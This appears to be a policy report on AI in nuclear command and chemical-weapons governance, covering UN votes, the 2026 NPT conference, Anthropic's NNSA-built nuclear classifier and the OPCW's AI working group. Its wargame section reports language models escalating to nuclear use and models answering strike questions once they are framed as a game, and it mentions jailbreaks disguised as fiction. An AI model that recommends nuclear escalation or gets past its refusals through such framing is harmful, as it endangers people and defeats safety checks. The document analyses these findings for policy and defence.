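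Mexico's AI text received 118 votes in favour. On the same day, 119 states voted for the annual resolution on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined. Mexico therefore seems to have won roughly the majority that disarmament texts usually get. But only nine states opposed its text, while 45 opposed the treaty resolution. Japan, for example, voted against the treaty resolution but abstained on the AI text. America's allies evidently found Mexico's subject easier to accept than a ban on nuclear weapons.

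Mexico made concessions in drafting the text. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

It is not yet clear whether Mexico has brought a second text on AI to the 2026 session. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) shows that the disarmament committee was voting on nuclear texts by 27 October, when 150 states supported Japan's yearly resolution, but it mentions no text on AI.

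### What a promise of human control rules out

Russia's point about definitions has some merit, though it was also convenient for Russia. Switzerland, which voted the other way, said that the resolution did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons. Applying the official wordings to systems that a state might build shows the gap. The answers below follow the plain meaning of the words, and a government could contest several of them.

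| What a state builds | Biden and Xi: control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | 2022 pledge: control over actions critical to informing and executing it | Resolution 80/23: control and oversight over command systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer that launches when sensors report an attack | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A computer that launches under instructions a leader approved years earlier | Arguable | Probably ruled out | Probably ruled out |
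| AI that combines warning data and recommends a launch, with minutes for a leader to approve | Allowed | Arguable | Arguable |
| AI in conventional intelligence that ends up shaping a nuclear assessment | Allowed | Arguable | Probably not covered |

Only the first row is simple. The second describes something like Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, whose defenders could say that a human did decide, just earlier than usual. Nobody in the Biden-Xi exchange specified when the human must decide. A leader who approves a set of rules in peacetime has exercised some control, but without knowing anything about the crisis in which the machine will apply them.

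The third row matters more because it is closer to what states want. A human formally makes the decision, even if the leader has no way to recognise a false alarm. The 2022 pledge seems to go further, since it also covers the information behind the decision. But "involvement" might mean a team of analysts checking the raw sensor data, or one officer watching a screen and passing the result on.

Read literally, the same pledge would also forbid too much. Executing a launch order involves a great deal of automation, and a ballistic missile steers itself after leaving the silo. The three governments obviously did not mean to promise human control of each of these steps. They must have a narrower idea of which actions are "critical", and without knowing it, an outsider cannot tell whether a given use of AI breaks the pledge.

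*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research foundation ORF, reproduces a comparison of how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss AI in nuclear command, by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. Sources from all three countries show interest in using AI for early warning, for helping commanders decide and for targeting, and the Russian sources also mention planning for retaliation. These are mostly tasks from the lower half of the table. The pledges are vaguest about the uses that interest governments and clearest about automatic launch, which few governments seem to want.

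Agreeing on definitions would not solve the problem of verifying compliance. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a state could change its software as soon as they had left. Examining the software would also not be enough, because whether a human really has control depends on how much time the person gets, what other information is available and what happens to an officer who disagrees with the machine's output. Those details are in war plans and training manuals, which a nuclear-armed state would be extremely reluctant to show anyone. ORF describes the non-nuclear states' worry that this uncertainty will make rivals more suspicious of one another. The General Assembly's remedy is voluntary disclosure "without prejudice to national security", an exception that could cover nearly everything.

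States could conceivably make a more demanding promise, such as that no launch recommendation would rest on a single AI system, or that a leader would always hear from someone with a separate source of information. Either promise would address false alarms more directly than a promise of "human control" does. Outsiders still could not verify it, but government officials would know what they had to design for.

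Even the vague version of the pledge is useful because it excludes full automation. A government could later want a fully automated system, even if AI Frontiers is right that none does today, and an official who opposes the idea could then point to a published commitment. The pledge can also reduce the pressure each side feels to automate because it suspects the other of doing so. How much it does this depends on whether the rivals believe each other, and one sentence may not be enough to create that trust between Washington and Beijing.

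Nuclear diplomacy has always relied on statements that nobody can verify. The principle that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" has no inspection system either, yet diplomats kept it in the last draft at the 2026 NPT conference. Other states can quote such statements when a government seems to be moving away from them. Australia described the resolution as a signal that the international community expects human control and some openness about nuclear doctrine. RSIS values it mainly as a starting point for talks on what human control and oversight mean. India abstained, but its explanation made it the fifth of the nine nuclear-armed states to say in some form that humans will decide.

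These benefits are modest, and the pledge helps most where the danger is already lowest. It is a reasonable safeguard against a "dead hand", a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, but it does very little to reduce the risk that a president receives a wrong assessment from a system that meets every official definition of human control.

### The 2026 NPT review conference

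The NPT review conference opened in New York less than five months after the General Assembly asked treaty members to take the matter up. Not every government concerned about nuclear risk brought a proposal on AI. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) came from twelve states, including Mexico itself. Of the eleven risk-reduction measures it lists as useful, the closest to the subject concerns vulnerabilities from "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". Another section welcomes a different resolution of 1 December, on verifying disarmament, but the pages on nuclear risk do not mention resolution 80/23. The group also includes Japan, which had abstained on resolution 80/23, and a joint paper can include only what all its members accept.

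The first draft of the conference's outcome document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and mentioned measures against interference in command and control. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated the draft early to leave time for negotiation. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) describes the support for wording on human control of command systems as unusually broad at first. Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, all backed some version of such wording. Cambodia stressed that no state could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

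Russia objected that the reference to human control was unnecessary. By the fourth revision, which delegates received in the early hours of the final day, 22 May, the draft no longer mentioned it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares that revision with the first draft and finds that the later text instead has more developed language on discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. States can meet a commitment to discuss these technologies without changing their command systems.

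Russia's two explanations are hard to reconcile. In October it said that the world was not ready for commitments on human control because nobody had defined it. In May it said that the reference was not needed. Either position would let Russia avoid the commitment, which suggests that avoiding it mattered more to Russia than the reason given.

Sethi and Samudra argue that the nuclear-armed states rejected even softer wording than that of resolution 80/23 because they want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip. That is possible, but the only objection they describe is Russia's, and three of the other four nuclear-weapon states had included a pledge of human control in a 2022 NPT paper. There is better evidence that the five cooperated on the document as a whole. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five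 worked together to remove specific commitments that would have reduced the number or importance of their weapons. It is unclear whether the other four wanted the AI wording removed or were merely content to let Russia remove it.

The majority sometimes held firm. Flatoff and Kimball describe how supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty defeated American attempts to delete language in its favour, which had appeared in NPT documents for decades. Human control of AI had no such history, since NPT members last agreed on a full outcome document in 2010. Delegates also had many other losses to worry about as the draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. In the final round, Viet removed the paragraphs on North Korea's nuclear programme and the safety of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, apparently to satisfy Russia. This made several European states, Japan and South Korea very unhappy.

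The conference failed over other issues, chiefly a sentence opposing an Iranian nuclear weapon, which the United States wanted and Iran rejected. Viet decided that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward for adoption. He told reporters that no single state had blocked it.

The wording on AI and nuclear command, which would have been the NPT's first, had already been dropped from the draft when the quarrel over Iran prevented consensus. The American delegate said afterwards that his government would have joined a consensus on the fourth revision. If Iran had done the same, the members would have adopted a document with a general line about emerging technologies and no promise of human control. Supporters of such a promise will have no agreed NPT language to build on when preparatory meetings begin in 2028 for the next review conference in 2031.

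Strategists had been writing about AI in nuclear command for years. Delegates knew enough to put a sentence on human control in the first draft, and many governments supported the sentence. More research would not have answered Russia's objection that it was unnecessary, and because the forum works by consensus, Russia did not have to show that the experts were wrong. The states that knew the most about nuclear command also had the most to lose from a rule about it. NPT members have so far agreed on no text about AI, and the General Assembly resolution on the subject passed without the support of any nuclear-armed state.

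## Nuclear experts testing and advising on frontier models

Most nuclear specialists who write about AI have not examined an AI model, because they study how AI in general might affect nuclear warning and deterrence. Since about 2024, a smaller group has worked on frontier models themselves. Some run simulations in which language models lead imaginary countries, to see whether a nuclear war breaks out. Others help a developer recognise users who may be trying to build a nuclear weapon.

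### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2024, and most later work refers to it. They had language models run invented nations that could sign trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All the models escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), though peaceful actions remained more common. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) add in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that arms races between the simulated nations rarely ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, which makes safeguards hard to design.

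*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate game. Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

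In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained "territory" in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

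At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

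All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

The rules probably explain some of this. A player gains territory by escalating further than its opponent, which gives it a reason to do so every turn. The rules also treat a war as mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war in the same turn, so a state that launches everything alone can win. Two games ended with a knockout nuclear strike on the deadline turn. In a real war, the victim would be expected to strike back with its surviving missiles. The instructions also encouraged escalation. The aggressor's instructions in one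 scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario.

Two later tests produced much less nuclear use, though both differ too much from Payne's to count as replications. Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, report one of them in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute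 on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The result is only suggestive, because each of the three cases had only a few runs.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the AI company Scale AI, replaced the game with multiple-choice questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the team put versions of them to eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2. About half the scenarios were crises in which the model advised a named nuclear-armed state. The model could recommend doing nothing, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on these crises, and threatening to use them in between 8 and 22 per cent.

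### Whether a game predicts advice in a real crisis

The gap between 95 per cent and under 2 per cent is partly a matter of counting. Payne counted games in which anybody used a nuclear weapon at any point, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, and so about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

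1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47,

or nearly half of all games. Decisions in a crisis are not really independent, so this is only a rough illustration. But it means that a model which almost never recommends a nuclear strike when someone asks it once may well recommend one during a long crisis in which officials ask it dozens of times. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the tests, such as Payne's rules or the presence of an opponent.

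Experts disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data. League and Dawson suspect that models escalate because of the goals a game gives its players. They propose testing this cheaply by running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying the goals and the way players enter their moves.

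Panda and Reddie also object to treating these games as evidence about human crises. Specialists use wargames to study how people make decisions under pressure, but a game between language models provides data about language models. This is a good objection to using Payne's results to predict what Washington or Moscow would do, though it matters less if the question is what a model would recommend to an official.

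Even on that narrower question, the games are weak evidence. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested took part once the same decision became a move in an academic game. A game can therefore produce recommendations that the same model would decline to give an official. A model advising real officials would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that these could change its behaviour. There is also little to compare the models' answers with, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, and Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts.

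The instability of the answers is a more solid finding. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, shuffling the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. The models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of that difference may fairly reflect the two countries' doctrines.

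League and Dawson's result is also less reassuring than it first looks, because a government might well tell its staff to "resolve this dispute on our terms" during a crisis. If an ordinary political objective is enough to make a model recommend nuclear use, it doesn't help officials much to learn that the recommendation came from the objective rather than the model.

### Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration

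Nuclear experts' closest work with an AI developer concerns the spread of nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Claude (trying to get dangerous information out of it) in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

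Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email. To test it, they generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The company refined the classifier and repeated the process. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to August 2025, when the classifier was already monitoring part of Claude's traffic.

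In the published test, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Its errors were therefore all missed weapons queries, which made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none in a sample of 80.

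That matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. As with early-warning systems, even a low rate of false alarms can produce many more false alarms than true ones. Anthropic found some false alarms after deployment, when events in the Middle East led many users to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, identified these as discussion of the news. The company says the classifier also correctly flagged worrying content, but the example it gives came from its own staff, who were testing Claude's defences and did not know about the classifier.

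Anthropic could hardly have done this work alone. Its staff could write hundreds of alarming questions about nuclear weapons without knowing which answers would help somebody build one, because much of that knowledge is secret. NNSA has the knowledge but could not hand it all over, so it prepared the list of indicators at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so both sides worked with artificial prompts. This secrecy also means that outsiders cannot check whether the indicators are the right ones and have to trust a company describing its own product and a government agency that cannot explain its reasons.

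The classifier is also limited to conversations on Anthropic's own service, so it can do nothing about models that people download and run themselves. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they would be free to ignore it. The cooperation also depends on good relations between a company and a government. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled over AI safeguards, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the dispute as a lesson for everybody who works on AI and nuclear weapons.

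### What nuclear experts can offer AI safety

The Federation of American Scientists published that report in March 2026, after a roundtable in Washington on 10 February. More than 60 people from government, universities, think tanks and industry attended. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, was a partner and paid for the event. Several speakers described a "translation problem" in which policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules for them, while developers know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems might behave in a crisis. The Federation suggests regular exchanges between developers, nuclear laboratories and the armed forces. It also suggests that the government test people and AI together, not just the model alone.

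This is useful advice, but much of the roundtable was about AI of any kind in the nuclear enterprise, from predicting equipment repairs to planning attacks. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, discussed proliferation more directly in a background paper for the roundtable. He expects AI to help states that already have data from nuclear tests improve their designs, but doubts that it will do much for states without such data. If he is right, a newcomer would gain less from a chatbot than existing nuclear powers would from their own specialised systems.

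In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome that also dealt mainly with governments. Kimball (2026), of the Arms Control Association, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the group urged governments to act now, with help from frontier developers and researchers, to avoid the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. He also proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" in command systems, regular reports by military officials and independent audits. On 14 July he joined Jason Pruet of OpenAI on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems, which suggests little more than that the two communities now talk to each other.

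In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Andrew Jones (2025) argues that nuclear policy experts should go further and help shape AI safety in general, because they have experience of technologies with both civilian and military uses, of managing escalation and of building norms between rivals. He suggests that they help developers improve their voluntary policies on catastrophic risks, including nuclear ones, and invite company staff to policy workshops and unofficial diplomatic talks. He accepts that states do not control AI the way they control nuclear weapons and that nobody has a reliable way to verify limits on it, but he sees these difficulties as a reason for nuclear experts to take part.

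Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more than the similarities. A reactor can produce electricity without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can look for the activities that only a weapons programme needs. AI has no equivalent dividing line, since the same model might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a poison. Reactors and centrifuges are also hard to move unnoticed, whereas anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Most of AI's builders are companies, which produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, compared with two from governments.

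Advanced computer chips are the most promising parallel with nuclear material, because a developer needs a lot of them and few companies can make them. But Ankit Panda, in another background paper for the Federation's roundtable, points out that nobody can set a threshold for dangerous amounts of computing power with much confidence, because a model's danger also depends on its data and training methods. The IAEA, by contrast, can say roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium is a "significant quantity", since physics determines how much a bomb needs. Participants at the roundtable doubted that governments could simply build an IAEA for AI.

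These objections are strong against copying the NPT or the IAEA, but much weaker against asking nuclear experts for help with particular problems. NNSA told Anthropic which conversations were worrying without needing a theory of how AI resembles the bomb. Panda also suggests borrowing from the American programme that checks whether people who work with nuclear weapons are reliable. Klyman and Piliero themselves recall that the United States shared the technology for coded locks, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union, and they would like rivals to share AI safety technology in the same way. Jones is most convincing when he proposes specific help of this kind. His broader claim, that experience with nuclear rivalry prepares people to govern AI, is harder to accept because private companies are doing most of the building.

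### Contact outside the treaty bodies

Nearly all of this contact bypassed the official arms-control bodies. Payne works at a university, and League and Dawson work at a weapons laboratory. Jensen's team came from a think tank and an AI company, and NNSA is an agency of one nuclear-armed state. None of them mentions a role for the IAEA, UNODA or an NPT meeting. The Federation of American Scientists and the Arms Control Association belong to the wider arms-control community, but they are private organisations and cannot make commitments for governments.

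This was probably unavoidable for the classifier. An international secretariat employs people from countries that the NPT forbids the United States to help build nuclear weapons, so the United States could hardly give it the secrets behind NNSA's list. But no comparable restriction prevents a treaty body from studying how models behave in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios, prompts and responses, so NPT members could ask a nuclear-armed state to run similar tests on any language model it wants to use in crisis planning and report how often the answers changed.

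## The chemical weapons organisation from early monitoring to its 2026 AI report

Scientists have been advising the OPCW on AI for almost a decade. Its Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) discussed the subject at a workshop in 2017, the same year that RAND held its workshops on nuclear stability. A temporary group of 15 experts, one of whom worked at Google DeepMind, spent 2025 studying what AI means for the CWC. NPT members have no such panel. The group's report, published in March 2026, is mostly about how the OPCW could use AI in its own work, and deals only briefly with whether a frontier model could help somebody make a chemical weapon.

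### Watching AI from 2012 to 2023

The working group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traces the board's interest in AI back to 2012, but this reads too much into what the board wrote that year. In October 2012, the board noted that scientists were sharing more data and that databases of chemicals were growing, particularly for chemicals that affect living things. AI models later learned from this kind of data, but the board was writing about the databases.

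AI came up in 2017 at a workshop in Brazil that the board organised with chemists' associations and science academies. In 2018 the board included a section on big data, informatics and AI in its report to the CWC's review conference, and recommended that it and the OPCW's staff keep assessing these fields. The board did not hold a workshop on AI in chemistry until June 2022. That two-day workshop covered subjects such as drug discovery, automation and software that plans how to make a chemical. In February 2023 the board recommended that the OPCW "closely monitor the rapid development in AI-assisted chemistry" and consider the opportunities as well as the risks.

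That is not much activity for eleven years, and RAND and SIPRI produced far more detailed work on AI and nuclear stability between 2018 and 2020 alone. But the board's reports went directly to member states at their review conferences, while SIPRI relied on diplomats choosing to read its work.

### The drug-discovery demonstration of 2022

In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the experiment in which drug-design software proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The idea came from an invitation for their company to speak about the misuse of AI in drug discovery at a Swiss conference on how new science affects the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

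The number attracted a lot of attention, but its importance is easy to overstate because the molecules' toxicity was only predicted. The experiment did not show that anyone could make them, produce them in quantity or use them as weapons. Terrorists also have little need for new poisons, since existing ones are deadly enough.

Making a chemical is often much harder than drawing one. Stanisław Jastrzębski, of the Polish company molecule.one, later told the working group that an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of chemical reactions fail. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), he also cited a paper from the drug company Merck that found a 35 per cent failure rate for one type of reaction. Suppose that a molecule takes five reactions to make and that each has a 35 per cent chance of failing. The chance that all five work at the first attempt is

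0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12,

or about one in eight. An experienced chemist improves these odds by noticing what went wrong and trying again, but a list of molecules provides none of that experience.

New molecules also worry the OPCW because its routine checks rely heavily on schedules, which are lists of chemicals that states must declare. According to the working group, thousands of chemicals related to known chemical warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside the current controls. A government that turned one of them into a weapon would still violate the CWC, but its declarations might look normal.

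It is hard to tell how much the demonstration influenced the OPCW. The board's 2022 workshop took place three months later and covered drug discovery, but the board was also acting on its own 2018 recommendation. In 2026 the working group devoted one paragraph to the demonstration, as an example of how AI can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemicals.

More practically, the group proposed using the same kind of software for defence. It recommended that the OPCW's staff look into AI tools that map the chemicals around known warfare agents and find ways of making those agents from uncontrolled ingredients. This is sensible because inspectors need to know about such gaps before a violator finds them. But the findings would also be useful to a violator, and the recommendation does not cover how to protect them, although the OPCW already has strict rules on confidential information.

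### Conferences and a decision in 2024

In April 2024 the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, brought ten experts on AI and its use in chemistry to The Hague for two days. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with AI risks, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and the consulting firm Accenture among the participants. In the nuclear field, Anthropic began working with NNSA the same month. NNSA staff then tested Claude for a year, while the experts in The Hague mainly told OPCW staff what AI could do.

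At the end of May the board recommended a temporary working group on AI. In late June Arias gave the main speech at a German government conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction, where he called for continuous discussion to ensure that AI helped arms control instead of undermining it. On 9 July he told the Executive Council that he would set up the group, which he could do without negotiating with the member states first. In his written response, which the OPCW (2024) circulated that month, he agreed with the board's recommendation.

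With British support, the OPCW also started an AI Research Challenge to find new ways of using AI in its work. The working group expected useful results on predicting the properties of chemicals and on chemical forensics, which tries to establish where a sample came from.

In October Morocco and the OPCW held a three-day conference in Rabat on AI and the CWC. The 190 participants included diplomats, academics and people from the chemical industry. They came from all five of the OPCW's regional groups, but from only 46 of the CWC's 193 member states. The conference's title referred to AI's role in "advancing the implementation" of the convention. The OPCW (2025) reports that participants discussed risks, but also stressed that every region should share in the benefits of AI and that it could help developing countries carry out their treaty duties.

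Some outsiders wanted more attention to the dangers. A month after the Rabat meeting, *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Weapons Regulation* (Roul and Kiyaei, 2024) called on the annual conference of member states to take "proactive measures" against threats from AI.

### The working group of 2025

The working group had a one-year mandate from January 2025. Three of its 15 members sat on the board and the other 12 came from outside. Most were university scientists, but the group also included an Austrian army officer and several people from companies. Its chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, worked at Accenture. Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind led the subgroup on making chemicals with AI and automated equipment. That subgroup also wrote most of the report's material on misuse.

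The group met in The Hague in April and September. In June it met in Shanghai, at a centre for AI cooperation between China and the other BRICS countries, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). The European Union and the United States helped to fund the group's work. The United States and China thus both supported a project on AI and weapons in the year that the United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command and China abstained, though supporting a scientific study is much easier than accepting a commitment.

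The members heard 26 presentations: 13 from outside experts, ten from members and three from OPCW staff. Google DeepMind was the only frontier developer with a member in the group or a speaker on its programme. IBM, the chipmaker Nvidia and several companies that make software for chemists also sent speakers. The lists of members and speakers include no one from OpenAI, Anthropic or any government institute that tests frontier models.

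Arias had asked the group to cover six technical areas, such as predicting how to synthesise a chemical, combining data from several sensors, and training inspectors in simulations. He also asked it to look for signs of misuse and for existing safeguards. None of the six areas dealt with general-purpose AI as such, or with how much a novice could learn from it. The group's report follows this list closely, which largely explains why it does not focus on frontier models.

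### What DeepMind told the group

Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind spoke at the April meeting about "thinking models", frontier models that work through a problem in steps before answering. She said that they had doctorate-level knowledge in several sciences, were improving within weeks, and could break a complicated task into smaller ones and use other software to carry them out.

Iljazi then explained how her team deals with dangerous uses. It first studies who might misuse a model and how, partly by attacking the model itself. It then tests whether the model's abilities cross certain limits, and finally adds protections, such as removing dangerous material from the training data and training the model to refuse harmful requests. The team was also exploring classifiers that monitor for malicious intent over time, similar to the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA.

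The group addressed frontier AI most directly in the discussion afterwards. Several members worried that a language model could help someone make or buy a chemical weapon, particularly if the person combined several models. Others brought up "jailbreaks", such as disguising a dangerous request as fiction. Iljazi and others replied that newer models resisted these tricks better but not perfectly. The members also asked whether existing tests could detect new threats, and wanted international coordination on how companies run these tests.

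These were good questions, and any of them could have become a recommendation, but the final report includes none of that kind. The OPCW's chemists and inspectors know far more about chemical weapons than most AI companies do, so the organisation could, for example, have offered to comment on a developer's chemical tests.

### Laboratories that a user never enters

The report's analysis of misuse concentrates on chemistry software and automated laboratories. In the past, making a chemical warfare agent required ingredients, equipment and a lot of practical knowledge, which chemists acquire mainly through trial and error in the laboratory. AI can now suggest a series of reactions and the conditions for each. Some companies that sell such software do little to check who uses it.

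A "cloud lab" carries out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. The customer does not buy the ingredients or touch the equipment. RAND has identified 15 organisations that offer such services. In a "self-driving" laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. The working group thought that these services could weaken the old method of detecting a weapons programme by watching who buys certain chemicals and machines. The provider would have to check its customers and keep records of what they ordered.

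How soon this will matter is less clear. At the April meeting, Kuiper's subgroup regarded planning a synthesis as "largely a solved problem" but did not yet consider remote laboratories a reliable way to make chemicals. Jastrzębski thought almost the opposite, that the robots were good enough but automated chemistry still lacked planning software accurate enough to direct them. Matthew Gaunt, a Cambridge chemist and member of the group, thought truly predictive models of chemistry were decades away.

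On the other side, Jason Hein of the University of British Columbia, another member, described equipment that had guided a first-year student through a complex synthesis, for instance by signalling when the reaction was going too fast. His example shows that automation can replace some practical knowledge, though specialists had built the equipment for the purpose.

These views can be reconciled, because software may be good at finding routes that look right on paper but poor at predicting whether they will work in the laboratory. For someone without training, predicting what will work is the more serious problem. The report's discussion of misuse covers falling barriers at length but omits the failure rates that Jastrzębski presented, which makes the danger from planning software look somewhat more immediate than the evidence the group heard would support.

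### AI for the OPCW's own work

The group was much more specific about what AI could do for the OPCW. Its best example is processing the declarations that about 90 member states send about their chemical industries and any chemicals on the schedules. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including handwriting, so OPCW staff have to type in their declarations. A declaration can be half a page long or more than 2,000 pages, in any of six languages.

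The group proposed a system that would convert these documents into text, translate them, extract the important figures and store them in a searchable database. One use would be to compare what trading partners declare. If one country reports exporting 100 tonnes of a scheduled chemical and the buyer reports importing 80, the software could flag the difference to an analyst. The discrepancy might be a typing error, or 20 tonnes might have been diverted to make weapons.

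For that reason the software must never correct a declaration, even if it contains an obvious mistake. A member of staff would check each record against the original and approve it, and the system would record who had changed what. This describes human control more precisely than any of the nuclear pledges does. It is also far easier to achieve, because a person checking an import figure has much more time than one responding to incoming missiles.

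Such a system could not find what a state never declared. Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's director of verification, told the group that almost a third of member states had not passed laws to enforce their duties under the CWC, and that this led to significant underreporting. She also saw classified data and members' disagreement over how to define risk in inspections as limits on AI in verification. Better software would help the OPCW with the declarations it receives, but missing declarations are a political and legal problem.

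The group took much of its advice from the nuclear inspectors at the IAEA. The IAEA department that checks civilian nuclear material already has its own chatbot and is developing language-model tools to process states' reports, on computers with no connection to the internet. The working group recommended that the OPCW acquire similar systems. So the nuclear field is ahead here too, but the department doing this work has played little part in the debate about nuclear command.

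Chemical detectors, like early-warning systems, raise false alarms. The group also recommended combining instruments that measure different properties of a substance, so that their errors are independent. It warned that an opponent might design a dangerous substance to look harmless to the AI.

### Counting the recommendations

The 16 recommendations confirm the report's emphasis. Some have more than one purpose, so the table sorts them by the main one.

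| Main purpose | What the working group recommended | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing or detecting misuse | Contact with vendors of chemistry software; partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals; a list of warning signs | 3 |
| Following AI in general, both risks and benefits | Monitoring AI; monitoring automated laboratories; links with other organisations | 3 |
| Using AI at the OPCW | Declarations; other verification work; detectors; AI staff; extended-reality training; simulated facilities; a chatbot; a map of possible chemical threats | 8 |
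| Building capacity in member states | A training programme; partnerships between states with more and less AI expertise | 2 |

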